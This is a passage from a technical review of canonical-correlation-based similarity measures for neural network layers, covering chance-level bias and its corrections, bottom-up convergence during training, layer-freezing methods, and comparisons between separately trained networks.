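Because the chance level depends on width, it can distort comparisons between layers of different sizes. With 10,000 examples, a layer of 64 neurons has an expected mean squared similarity of 0.006 with an unrelated layer of 64 neurons, but 0.051 with an unrelated layer of 512. Tests that look for corresponding layers can therefore favour the wider of two candidates just because it is wider. When Morcos and colleagues compared networks of different widths, they controlled for this by using 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer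 of each network.

### Real correlations that chance hides

Chance raises real correlations too, and it can hide weak ones completely. Bao and colleagues study the case where only a few true correlations are above zero. Let r be the square of a true correlation. It stands out from the chance correlations only if

r > √( c₁c₂ / ((1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)) ),

and the square of the observed correlation is then close to

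r(1 − c₁ + c₁/r)(1 − c₂ + c₂/r).

When each layer has ten examples per neuron, the threshold for the squared correlation r is 1/9, so a true correlation below 1/3 is lost among the chance correlations, which reach 0.6. A true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.65, and one of 0.9 as 0.92.

Bao and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 5,000 samples and two sets of 500 and 1,000 variables. True correlations of 0.71, 0.63 and 0.55 were estimated at about 0.81, 0.77 and 0.74. A fourth, of 0.40, was just below the threshold, and its estimate stayed at the chance limit of 0.71.

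Above the threshold, one can solve the formula for r to recover the true correlation. This correction would work well for neural networks if most directions in the two layers were unrelated, but two layers trained on the same task may well have hundreds of moderate correlations, which the theory doesn't cover.

### Too few neurons

Recording too few neurons can have the opposite effect and make the measured similarity too low. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show this in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* for comparisons between a network and a brain region, where neuroscientists can record only a small part of the region. Their version of CCA is the mean squared similarity between the top ten principal components of the network and those of the brain region, so it is closer to SVCCA than to plain CCA.

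Kang and colleagues hold the set of inputs fixed and model the recorded neurons as random weighted sums of the full population. With few neurons, the principal components of the sample point in different directions from those of the population. Components with large variance still appear in the sample, but a weaker one can fall below a critical strength that depends on the ratio of inputs to neurons. Its sample version then spreads over many unrelated directions, which Kang and colleagues call delocalization, and the sample no longer shows the agreement between the true components.

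Their theory closely predicted how far the components of a ResNet18 image classifier moved when they sampled its activations. In recordings from primate visual cortex, they found that similarity to a model could be severely underestimated even with a moderate number of neurons.

The underestimate depends on using a fixed number of strong components. Comparing ten neurons from a layer with the whole layer using plain CCA gives 1, because the ten neurons lie inside the layer's subspace. The top components of those ten neurons would match those of the full layer much less well.

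Kang and colleagues also propose a correction. They assume that the population's variances follow a power law, estimate its rate of decay from the sample, and calculate how much sampling should have distorted each component. They then search for the true overlaps that best explain the observed ones. The correction works only for the first few components, because the sample contains too little information about the rest. Researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial network, so they need the correction only if they sample neurons to save computation or to equalize widths.

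### Small batches

When a dataset is large, people may compute a score on small batches and average the results. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't lower the score expected by chance. For two layers of 512 neurons and batches of 1,000 examples, at least 25 correlations in every batch are forced to equal 1, and unrelated layers have a mean squared similarity of about 0.51 no matter how many batches are averaged.

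In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) planned to compare several similarity scores using batches of 100 or 1,000 examples, but they had trouble computing SVCCA and PWCCA. One of their test networks was a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Its representations had 512 dimensions, so with 100 examples the covariance matrices had no inverse. Even with more examples than dimensions, both scores could vary from batch to batch, and sometimes the computation failed. This happened most often when the batch size was close to the number of dimensions. Soares and colleagues therefore left both scores out of their three batched experiments.

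These failures are evidence against using small batches more than against SVCCA and PWCCA in general. In another experiment, Soares and colleagues reported both scores for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 validation images at once, or about 20 examples per dimension.

They also measured chance levels directly, by comparing independent sets of uniformly distributed random points. As they varied the number of points and dimensions, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA scores covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, and in some settings the unrelated sets looked almost perfectly aligned. SVCCA's 99% rule could drop few directions because the variance was spread evenly across them. Their own triplet index is the share of triplets of examples in which the same one of two examples is closer to the third in both layers. Its chance level stays at about 0.5 for any number of examples or dimensions.

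### More examples and shuffled baselines

The most direct remedy is to use more examples. About 20 examples per neuron of the wider layer bring the chance level of mean squared CCA down to 0.05. Keeping the highest chance correlation between equally wide layers at 0.2 requires about 100 examples per neuron. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, these targets require roughly 82,000 and 410,000 examples. For the flattened convolutional layer with 98,304 neurons, even the first target requires nearly two million images.

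Treating each position in an image as an example adds rows, but neighbouring positions are similar, so a thousand positions from one image provide much less information than a thousand separate images. Formulas that assume independent examples therefore underestimate how many positions are needed.

When more data is not available, researchers can still measure the chance level by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input's activations in X are paired with a different input's activations in Y. Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two layers. Wang and colleagues describe tests of this kind in their biomedical tutorial.

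For mean squared CCA, the average over all shuffles is exactly p₂/(n − 1), whatever the distribution of the activations (if some of Y's neurons are redundant, p₂ is the rank of Y). When a centered vector q of length one is shuffled, the average square of an entry is 1/n. Because the entries sum to zero, the average product of two different entries is −1/(n(n − 1)). These averages are the same as for a random direction among centered vectors, so the earlier argument applies without any Gaussian assumption. Shuffles are therefore unnecessary for this score, but they are still useful for SVCCA, PWCCA and the plain mean. They take fairly little compute, since the shuffled layer doesn't have to be whitened again.

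A baseline shows whether a score is above chance, but subtracting it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose two layers of 512 neurons share 128 directions exactly and are otherwise unrelated, so the true mean squared similarity is 0.25. With 1,025 examples, the expected score is 0.57 and the chance level is 0.50, a difference of only 0.07. With 5,121 examples, the difference is 0.21, which is closer to the true value. If the wider layer has rank n − 1, shuffling doesn't help because the real and shuffled pairs both score 1.

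### Scoring on held-out data

Another option is to find the CCA weights on one half of the examples and measure the correlations on the other half. Wang and colleagues describe this for new participants in a study, and it works the same way for new inputs to a network. If the layers are unrelated, applying the first half's weights to the second half gives an expected correlation of about 0, which removes the upward bias.

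Held-out correlations tend to be too low, because weights estimated from limited data are not quite the best ones for the true relationship. This bias is smaller than the upward bias from measuring correlations on the same examples used to fit the weights, but halving the data makes it worse. Swapping the halves and averaging the results recovers some precision but requires running CCA twice.

Splitting the data doesn't avoid the problem in Theorem 1. If a layer has more neurons than the first half has examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit that half perfectly, and these weights give different results on the second half. Choosing among them requires another rule, such as preferring small weights. But the size of the weights depends on the scale of the neurons, so the score is no longer invariant.

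### Truncation and ridge

SVCCA's truncation reduces the number of dimensions that CCA can search. With 10,000 examples, the chance level of mean squared CCA is 0.002 for 20 components in each layer, compared with 0.05 for 500 neurons in each. However, choosing the number of components is difficult.

Song and colleagues prove that keeping more components never lowers any of the estimated correlations. Keeping too many makes the estimates too high, while keeping too few loses some of the shared signal. They illustrate this with 30 samples of two 20-dimensional datasets that shared three signals. Each dataset also had two stronger signals of its own. Keeping five components was best, because fewer would have missed some of the shared signals.

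Rules that keep a fixed percentage of the variance don't account for the number of examples. Song and colleagues say that such rules work only in specific situations. Truncation also changes what the score measures, since it now covers only the directions with the most variance.

The canonical ridge keeps all directions but penalizes large weights. This makes the computation possible even when there are more neurons than examples. The score depends on scale, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. The drawback is still having to choose κ.

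Ridge doesn't eliminate the chance level either, even when κ is so large that the score becomes linear CKA. If two unrelated Gaussian layers of p neurons have the same variance in every direction, their linear CKA is about p/(n + p). For 512 neurons, this is 0.33 with 1,025 examples and 0.09 with 5,121, only a little below the values for mean squared CCA. The improvement is larger if a few directions dominate each layer, because CKA then behaves as if the layers were much narrower.

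### Bartlett's test

Bartlett's test starts from the hypothesis that only the first k canonical correlations are real and that the rest are due to chance. In the form that Morcos and colleagues give, the test statistic is

Tₖ = −( n − k − (p₁ + p₂ + 1)/2 + 1/ρ₁² + … + 1/ρₖ² ) · log[ (1 − ρₖ₊₁²)(1 − ρₖ₊₂²) … ].

High remaining correlations make the logarithm strongly negative and Tₖ large. If the hypothesis is true, Tₖ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (p₁ − k)(p₂ − k) degrees of freedom. One starts at k = 0 and increases k until Tₖ is no longer surprisingly large.

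Morcos and colleagues seem to have overstated how much computation the test needs, which was their reason for not using it. CCA itself takes most of the computation, and every step of the test reuses the same list of correlations. A more serious limitation is that the test needs many examples. With too few, some correlations are forced to equal 1. Even one of these among the remaining correlations makes the logarithm infinite, so the test rejects the hypothesis even for unrelated layers.

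Song and colleagues adapt a version of the test to small samples by applying it after truncation and choosing the number of components and the number of real correlations together. Their method assumes that the two datasets share only a few signals. Even a correct count does not measure similarity, and averaging only the correlations that pass the test would still give too high a value, because chance raises those too.

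## What the methods found about training

Comparing a layer with an earlier version of itself is easier than comparing layers from two networks. Both versions have the same width, so the similarity expected by chance stays the same throughout training, and their neurons correspond one to one. The SVCCA and PWCCA papers both used such comparisons to find the order in which a network's layers settle.

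### Each layer against its own final state

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer of a network at many steps during training with the same layer at the end of training. Plotting the SVCCA score against the training step gives one curve per layer. Every curve ends at 1 because the last comparison is between a layer and itself. A layer whose curve rises early counts as converging early.

In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, layers near the input approached their final state sooner than later layers, a pattern called bottom-up convergence. One network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and the other was a residual network with thirty blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. The layers of a stacked LSTM (a common kind of recurrent network) trained on the Penn Treebank converged in the same order.

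Raghu and colleagues mention in a figure caption that the very top layers were an exception. This may be because training moves the ten outputs towards the same labels from the first step, though that explanation is not theirs. Once a network classifies most images correctly, its outputs must already correlate strongly with its final outputs, even if the layers below are still changing.

Differences in chance level probably did not produce the bottom-up order. When each image position counts as an example, the convolutional layers have many rows and few columns. The fully connected layers have one row per image and hundreds of columns, so their chance level is higher. This should make the later layers look closer to their final state early in training, but the curves show the opposite.

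### Two-layer and deeper LSTMs

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiment on LSTMs with PWCCA. Shallow LSTMs converged bottom-up on both the Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2, and so did a deeper LSTM on WikiText-2. But when they replaced PWCCA's weighted average with a plain mean, the pattern in the deeper LSTM changed noticeably.

Morcos and colleagues conclude that PWCCA's weighting matters and that PWCCA more accurately shows the order in which layers converge. They support this with cosine and Euclidean distance, which also showed bottom-up convergence, though with much more noise. Neither distance ignores invertible linear maps, so CCA's invariance to them can't be the source of the pattern.

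Still, the order depends on how much weight the weak directions are given. The result for the deeper LSTM is therefore best read as a claim about the directions that account for most of a layer's activations. The weak directions may well settle in a different order.

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found a counterexample to the earlier result that lower layers converge first. They trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and the lower layer converged slightly after the upper one. They suggest that the results differ because their training set was much larger, so the model had already seen plenty of data in the first epochs.

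This is plausible, since they compared the model only at the end of each epoch. The Penn Treebank has about a million words, so an epoch there is much shorter. If the lower layer leads only during the first few million tokens, the first Wikipedia checkpoint would come too late to show it. But then bottom-up convergence would describe only a brief early phase of training.

### A language model compared with taggers

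Saphra and Lopez mainly used SVCCA to find out when a language model learns different kinds of linguistic structure. They trained separate one-layer LSTMs, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. The labels were parts of speech, semantic categories, or the Wikipedia article the word came from, which served as a proxy for its topic. After every epoch of the language model's training, they compared each of its layers with the corresponding layer of each finished tagger. They reasoned that if the language model represents parts of speech, it should resemble a model trained only to predict them.

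Two language models with the same design and data but different random initializations scored only about 0.64, so Saphra and Lopez treat this, rather than 1, as the practical upper limit for such a comparison. For a lower limit, they used taggers trained on shuffled labels. These scores were still well above zero, probably because the text itself shapes a tagger's layers even when the labels are meaningless.

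In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the tagger for broad part-of-speech categories. It was least similar to the topic tagger, and that similarity took longest to stabilize. The embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers for the recurrent layers, became less similar to the taggers' embeddings as training went on. Saphra and Lopez infer that language models first learn simple word properties that help with any language task, then replace some of them with more specialized ones.

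The comparison between parts of speech and topic is the most reliable because both taggers used the same Wikipedia articles, while the semantic tagger used different texts. The articles also came from the language model's training data, which Saphra and Lopez acknowledge may have raised the similarity. That could explain part of the gap between parts of speech and semantic categories.

The language model became more similar to the topic tagger during training, but it was consistently less similar to that tagger than to the one with shuffled topics. The similarity score is therefore not positive evidence that the language model represented topic.

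The more common way to study such questions is to train a small classifier, or probe, to predict the labels from the language model's activations. Saphra and Lopez tried this too, and the probes' results stayed fairly flat throughout training. They conclude that probes are ineffective for studying how a model learns. But the labels may have been readable from the start and remained so while the rest of the representation changed. Both results could be right, because a probe measures whether information is available, while SVCCA measures how much of the whole layer two models share.

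### Freeze Training

If the early layers finish first, there should be little reason to keep training them. Raghu and colleagues used this idea in Freeze Training, a method that stops updating layers one after another, starting from the input. In a convolutional network with L layers, layer l stops changing after a fraction l/L of the training run. In a residual network, whole blocks freeze on a similar schedule.

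Freeze Training saves computation in the backward pass, which calculates the weight changes from the output back towards the input. Once the first layers are frozen, the backward pass can stop before it reaches them. With ten layers that each need the same amount of computation, the average layer trains for 55% of the run, so Freeze Training skips 45% of the backward computation. The forward pass still has to go through every layer.

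Raghu and colleagues report that Freeze Training also improved generalization (accuracy on new images). They show this for both CIFAR-10 networks with curves averaged over ten runs. They compare the method to early stopping with a different stopping point for each layer.

Freeze training is only a weak test of bottom-up convergence. Its schedule is fixed and doesn't use the SVCCA scores. If a layer freezes before it converges, the later layers can adapt to it, so good accuracy doesn't show that the layer had converged. A stronger test would also freeze layers from the top down, or in random order, for the same total amount of training.

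The improvement in accuracy is slight evidence against the literal claim that the early layers had finished training. If they had, freezing them would have made no difference. The improvement suggests that they would have kept changing in ways that made the network's predictions worse.

### Later freezing systems

*FreezeOut* (2017), which appeared in the same month as the SVCCA paper, also froze layers progressively, but how well its fixed schedule worked depended on the architecture. It reports a 20% speedup without loss of accuracy for residual networks on CIFAR. For DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, saving up to 20% of training time reduced accuracy by 3%. VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, did not benefit.

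Later systems tried to detect when a layer is ready. *AutoFreeze* (2021) applied SVCCA to BERT-base during fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model continues training on a new task. On two text-classification datasets, the earlier layers again converged faster. The system itself uses gradients, the quantities that determine each weight update, because they are available during training while the final state is not. If Δ is a layer's accumulated gradient over an interval of training, the system computes

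η = | ‖Δ previous‖ − ‖Δ current‖ | / ‖Δ previous‖

and freezes the layers with the smallest relative change. It starts at the input and stops at the first layer that is still changing too much. *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) reports the same order of convergence in sparse training, where most of a network's weights are zero, and also freezes a layer only when all the layers before it are frozen.

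*Egeria* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used PWCCA to compare ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, at different points in a CIFAR-10 training run with its fully trained version. The first of the network's three groups of layers stopped moving closer to its final state around epoch 50, while the last group settled only at the end. However, the training schedule cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, at epochs 100 and 150. After each cut, the first group moved closer to its final state and then levelled off again.

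A level curve is therefore a poor sign that a layer has finished, and freezing a layer too early can reduce accuracy. When Wang, Sun and colleagues froze groups of layers at epoch 20 or 50, final accuracy fell by up to nearly 2%. A gradient-based rule like the one in AutoFreeze gave a 20% speedup but lowered accuracy by about 1%. They note that such losses are large in a field where a new method usually gains less than 1%.

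The Egeria system freezes groups of layers during training. It compares each group with a recent low-precision copy of the same network, because the fully trained network needed for the PWCCA comparison does not exist yet. Its measure, like CKA, starts from similarities between examples. Egeria freezes a group when the measured difference stops changing, and unfreezes all layers when the learning rate has fallen by a factor of ten. It reached the usual accuracy 19% to 43% faster on seven vision and language models.

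Egeria also stores the outputs of frozen layers on disk so that it can skip their forward pass, which took up to 35% of a training step's time. *SmartFRZ* (2024), which uses a trained predictor to choose which layers to freeze, describes earlier strategies as mostly heuristic and treats the forward pass as computation that freezing can't avoid. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) still calls storing the outputs a hypothetical solution, but accepts the premise that early layers often need no updates for much of training.

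The success of these systems is weaker evidence about the order in which layers converge than it seems. Freezing a middle layer while an earlier one is still training saves little computation, because the backward pass has to go through the middle layer anyway. AutoFreeze, Egeria and the sparse-training method therefore all freeze from the input upwards, whichever layer settles first. Wang, Sun and colleagues mention that individual front layers occasionally converge out of order, which is one reason they freeze layers in groups. The largest language model in these convergence measurements was BERT-base, from 2018, so the measurements don't show that much larger models converge in the same order.

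### Layers that hardly move

A layer can be close to its final state because it learned quickly or because it changed little during training. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) found clear signs that layers changed little in networks trained on medical images. They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks that started from random weights. The main task was to detect eye disease in about 250,000 retinal photographs, and they also used a set of chest X-rays.

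Pretraining hardly affected performance. On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50, which has 24 million weights, scored 96.7% with pretraining and 96.4% without it (on a scale where guessing gives 50%). Smaller networks, with one to eight million weights, scored almost as well.

In a CCA comparison of each layer before and after training on the medical task, the lowest layers were the most similar to their starting state, especially in ResNet-50, even when it started from random weights. The first layer of the randomly initialized ResNet-50 was therefore close to its final state before it had learned anything.

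A second measurement supports this. For pairs of ResNet-50 networks, the similarity of their first layers before training predicted their similarity afterwards, with an R² of 0.75 in one comparison and 0.84 in another. One comparison paired a pretrained network with a randomly initialized one, and the other paired two randomly initialized networks. This suggests that training did not thoroughly reshape these layers, because their starting points still mattered so much. The relation did not hold for ResNet-50's higher layers or for a smaller network.

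Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues also compared trained networks that had started from the same pretrained weights, and others that had started from different random weights.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Same pretrained weights | Different random weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 | 0.218 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 | 0.191 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 | 0.144 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 | 0.086 |
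| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 | 0.037 |

A shared initialization makes a large difference in the first layer and almost none in the last block. This fits the view that the lower layers keep much of their initialization while training rewrites the upper ones.

The decline from the first layer to the last within each column is harder to interpret. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues used the same number of image positions for each layer to make the layers comparable. An image gives 86,436 positions in the first layer but only 361 at the end of block 3, so the first layer's positions came from about 240 times fewer images. The first layer therefore probably had a smaller effective sample and a higher chance level, which may have inflated its scores. This does not explain the difference between the columns, which were sampled the same way.

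Further experiments showed that a random first layer's high similarity to its own final state did not mean it had learned what was useful. Giving ResNet-50 only the pretrained first layer, with random weights elsewhere, sped up training more than adding any later group of pretrained layers did. Hand-designed edge and stripe detectors worked as well in the first layer as the pretrained weights. A better first layer was therefore possible and useful, but a random first layer changed little during training.

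### Before and after a few steps of adaptation

A CCA-based prediction about which layers need training held up better in a study of meta-learning, where a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. MAML, a popular method, looks for initial weights that let the network learn a new task in a few training steps. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) investigated whether those steps substantially change the network's representations or mostly reuse existing ones.

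"Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?" compared each layer of a network before and after ten steps of adaptation to a new task. The main network had four convolutional layers and a final layer, the head, that chose between five classes of image. Mean CCA similarity was above 0.9 in all four convolutional layers and below 0.5 in the head. CKA gave the same pattern, which was already present a third of the way through training.

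The head has to change because each task assigns its five outputs to different classes. But CCA doesn't depend on the order of neurons, so reordering the outputs alone would leave the score at 1. The low score means the adapted head also uses different combinations of features.

Ten small steps on a handful of images might not change any layer much, so high similarity alone would be weak evidence for reuse. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues therefore also froze all four convolutional layers during adaptation. Accuracy fell only from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class, and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. They then trained networks with ANIL, a simplified method that never adapts these layers to individual tasks. Its accuracy was 46.7% and 61.5%, respectively, and each training step was about 1.7 times faster.

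*Making Graph Neural Networks Worth It for Low-Data Molecular Machine Learning* (2020) applied the same test to predicting molecular properties, a task where ANIL performed poorly. It used a graph neural network, which passes information between connected atoms. CCA similarity before and after adaptation was much lower here, both in the graph network and in the first ordinary layer after it. Across the two cases, similarity was high where adaptation was unnecessary and low where it was needed. Two cases are few, but they support CCA as a guide to freezing better than the training curves alone do.

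### Other explanations for the order

The bottom-up curves suggest that early layers learn first and then have nothing left to learn, but at least three other explanations are possible.

An early layer's activations may span nearly the same subspace before training as after it. In some networks this follows from linear algebra. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues has 64 filters, each applied to 3 × 3 patches of a colour image, which contain 27 numbers each. Let the matrix P hold one centered patch per row. Before any nonlinearity, the layer's activations are PW₀ at step 0 and PW_T at the end, where W₀ and W_T are 27 × 64 weight matrices. Random weights almost always give W₀ its maximum rank of 27, so the columns of PW₀ span the same subspace as the columns of P. That subspace contains every column of PW_T, whatever the filters learn, so the canonical correlations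 between PW₀ and PW_T are all 1.

With a nonlinearity, this result is no longer exact, but much of the overlap may remain. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues compared MAML networks with networks trained in other ways, averaging the scores over the first three convolutional layers. They also measured how well each kind of network classified new images given one example per class, without adaptation.

| Network compared with a MAML network | CCA | CKA | Accuracy |
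|---|---|---|---|
| Another MAML network | 0.51 | 0.83 | 48.4% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.48 | 0.79 | 39.7% |
| Untrained network | 0.40 | 0.72 | 32.9% |
| Network trained on all tasks at once | 0.28 | 0.65 | 26.5% |

The untrained network's CCA score was already almost four fifths of the score between two MAML networks. The scores rank the networks in the same order as accuracy does, but they start far above zero.

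It would therefore help to measure what fraction of the initial distance to its final state each layer has covered. Suppose an early layer's similarity to its final state rises from 0.80 to 0.95 by mid-training, while a late layer's rises from 0.20 to 0.80. Each has covered three quarters of its initial distance to 1, so by this measure they are learning at the same pace, even though the early layer looks much more converged on the usual plot.

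The second explanation is that later layers depend on earlier ones. When an early layer changes, the inputs to every later layer change, so later activations can move even if their own weights stay fixed. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues suggest that this explains a slight dip in similarity in their third and fourth convolutional layers. Some bottom-up order would then appear even if all layers' weights settled at the same time. This order is not inevitable, because later weights can compensate for earlier changes, and it reversed in Saphra and Lopez's LSTM.

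A layer's similarity to its own final state is a poor measure of its usefulness. A random first layer frozen at step 0 would have a similarity of 1 throughout training, so it would count as the fastest layer to converge. The ResNet-50 trained from random weights on retinal photographs came close to this case.

An experiment can separate these explanations by freezing one layer at a time at step t, training the others to the end, and measuring the loss of accuracy. Freezing the same layer at step 0 would show how much of its usefulness came from training. Wang, Sun and colleagues did part of this experiment by freezing groups of layers in ResNet-56 at epochs 20 and 50. The accuracy losses they found suggest that training beyond those points still mattered.

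## What the methods found about separately trained networks

Two networks trained from different random weights can have similar layers because they process the same images, because they have to produce the same labels, or because they have learned the same intermediate steps. Only the last reason would show that training tends to find one solution. The first two also raise similarity scores, so most findings about separately trained networks are hard to interpret.

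### The ends agree more than the middle

Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from two random initializations and compared the resulting networks. The first and last layers were similar, while the middle layers differed more. They note that this agrees with earlier neuron-matching experiments by Li and colleagues.

Some agreement between the first layers of two networks, and between their last hidden layers, is unavoidable. As explained earlier, almost any set of first-layer filters spans much of the same small subspace. Two accurate networks also have to produce similar outputs, which each network computes as weighted sums of the neurons in its last hidden layer. If two CIFAR-10 networks produced identical logits, their last hidden layers would share the directions of those logits even if they had nothing else in common.

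In the SVCCA paper, Raghu and colleagues trained two small fully connected networks to compute four simple functions of a single number, then compared the layers just before the output. The most active neurons in the two layers looked unrelated, but the top directions found by SVCCA looked almost identical, apart from their sign. The researchers concluded that the two layers contain nearly identical information.

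If a network's output layer is linear, as is usual in regression, each output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the layer before it. When two networks fit the same four functions well, the subspaces spanned by the neurons in that layer must therefore both contain close approximations of those functions. At least four canonical correlations between the two layers are then close to 1, whatever the rest of each 200-neuron layer contains.

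Raghu and colleagues also compared the convolutional layers of a plain convolutional network with those of a residual network. The lower layers were noticeably similar, and the similarity fell steadily towards the higher layers. The comparison left out the fully connected and output layers, so it could not have shown a rise in similarity there.

Raghu and colleagues flattened these layers and used the Fourier shortcut, which compares only one small block of channels at a time. This also keeps the chance level much lower than flattening normally would.

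### True labels and random labels

Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks that generalize end up more alike than networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with labels shuffled among the images. The second five all used the same shuffled labels, which stayed fixed throughout training. Shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show, so a network can fit them only by memorizing the training images.

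Every network had the same eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last, and reached nearly zero loss on its training data. For each image, Morcos and colleagues averaged each filter's output over all positions, giving one number per filter. They then measured the PWCCA distance between pairs of networks at each layer, using the training images. Each group of five gives ten pairs, and there are 25 pairs with one network from each group.

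In the early layers, all pairs were about equally similar. Morcos and colleagues suggest that any network needs edge detectors and similar features there, whatever labels it is trained on. The limited subspace could also produce this result, at least in the first layer.

In the later layers, the distances between networks trained on true labels were well above zero but much smaller than those between the memorizing networks. The five memorizing networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on true labels, although they had all learned the same shuffled labels.

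The groups also differed at the softmax layer, which turns the logits into class probabilities. On training images, the networks within each group had nearly identical softmax outputs, as expected of networks that fit their labels almost perfectly. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels had similar outputs. The memorizing networks therefore gave the same answers on the training set even though their later hidden layers differed, and that difference showed up in their outputs on new images. This is good evidence that networks can have matching outputs on a set of images without having matching hidden layers on those images, except perhaps just before the output.

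The main result does not depend on PWCCA's weights, since mean CCA similarity and SVCCA showed the same broad pattern. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not separate the two groups. The weights do affect the details. The networks trained on true labels became more similar to each other in the last two layers with PWCCA, but not with mean CCA. Mean CCA and SVCCA also gave larger distances than PWCCA in the early layers.

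Morcos and colleagues describe these differences as features that the other scores miss. But nobody knows the true similarity of these layers, so the experiment can't show which score is right. In the last two layers, training may instead concentrate the variance in a few directions that separate the classes. PWCCA would then give more weight to directions that the networks have to share because of their outputs.

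The design is also confounded, because the labels changed along with the networks' ability to generalize. Unlike shuffled labels, true labels group images that look alike. Networks might learn more similar representations whenever the labels do this, even if they generalize badly. Testing this would require networks that were trained on the same labels and differ only in how well they generalize.

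### Wider networks are more alike

In their second experiment, Morcos and colleagues kept the true labels and varied the width of the networks. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer by one of thirteen factors, from 0.25 to 7, and trained five networks at each width. They were motivated by the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network is likely to succeed because it probably contains a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights. If wide networks tend to contain the same lucky subnetwork, they should end up more alike than narrow ones.

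The final convolutional layer had 128 filters in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. To control for width, Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from this layer in every network. They expected any remaining bias to make wide networks look less similar than they are, since the sample leaves out most of a wide layer.

Wider networks were clearly more similar after training. As a control, Morcos and colleagues also compared the networks before training.

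| Approximate PWCCA distance | Narrowest networks | Widest networks | Decrease with width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| After training | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Decrease with training | 0.20 | 0.35 | |

The control shows that most of the effect of width appears only with training, and that untrained networks are already fairly similar, with scores of 0.33 to 0.37. Chance explains little of this similarity, since two unrelated sets of 128 filters would have a mean CCA similarity of about 0.10 even with only 10,000 images. The rest presumably comes from the shared architecture and images, because even a random filter responds to an image's brightness and colour.

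Morcos and colleagues say their result is consistent with a theory in which each unit of an extremely wide network behaves like a random draw from one fixed distribution of functions, called a Gaussian process. If two layers had enough such units, they would span the same subspace and the CCA distance between them would go to zero.

However, the experiment can't test this prediction, because it compared only 128 filters from each network. If all filters are draws from the same distribution, then 128 draws from one network and 128 from another will be equally far apart on average, however many other filters the networks have. The distance between untrained networks should therefore level off as width grows, and it did at around 1,000 filters. The much larger decrease after training needs another explanation. Training may make the filters of a wide layer more redundant, so that any 128 of them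 respond mainly along the same few directions, which PWCCA weights most heavily.

Kornblith and colleagues found the same effect of width with CKA, using ten networks and the CIFAR-10 test images. Similarity approached 1 as the networks grew wider, and it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. The effect is therefore less likely to be an artifact of PWCCA, although CKA's chance level also rises with width.

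The networks were also generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest networks. Networks of a given width therefore seem to share something that changes with width, so a narrow network is not simply a noisier copy of a wide one.

### Distance as a predictor of accuracy

The wider networks were also more accurate on test images. Across pairs of networks, Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and PWCCA distance. They computed the distance from training images alone, so they suggest it could predict test accuracy without a validation set. They also wonder whether training networks to be similar would make them more accurate.

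Width changed both accuracy and similarity, so it could explain the strong correlation between them. If widening a network improves its accuracy and separately makes its layers more similar, the two will correlate closely even if neither affects the other. The number of weights would probably also correlate well with accuracy here, and it is easier to compute.

The 130 pairs of equal-width networks are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. They come from only five networks at each of thirteen widths, so many pairs share a network and are not independent, and networks of the same width probably have similar accuracies. The correlation therefore rests mainly on thirteen widths of one architecture on one dataset. To replace a validation set, the distance would have to predict accuracy among groups of networks with the same width, such as groups trained with different amounts of data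 or regularization.

The comparison of networks trained on true and shuffled labels provides some independent support, since the networks that failed to generalize were also less similar to each other. But that experiment has its own confound, and practitioners would rarely need help telling those two groups apart.

### Two hundred networks and five learning rates

In their third experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture but different initializations and learning rates. They measured the distance between the eighth layers of every pair, which gives 19,900 comparisons. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. One cluster was very different from the other four.

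All the networks had similar training losses, and many had similar test accuracies, so comparing only loss and accuracy would have missed many of these differences. Morcos and colleagues conclude that training can lead to several kinds of solution, depending largely on the optimization settings.

They had already found the same groups by deleting more and more filters from these networks and measuring how quickly performance fell. When they plotted each network's robustness to deletion against its generalization error and coloured the points by CCA cluster, the colours separated almost perfectly. This agreement makes it unlikely that the clusters are an accident of PWCCA.

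The two methods may still both be responding to how many directions a layer's activity uses. If one learning rate produces layers whose activity is concentrated in a few directions spread over many filters, and another produces layers that use many directions, the first kind of network could lose more filters before its performance fell. The two kinds would also have different PWCCA scores, because the weights depend on how variance is distributed. The clusters could then reflect the number of directions a layer uses as much as what those directions represent. Morcos and colleagues say they do not know what distinguishes the clusters.

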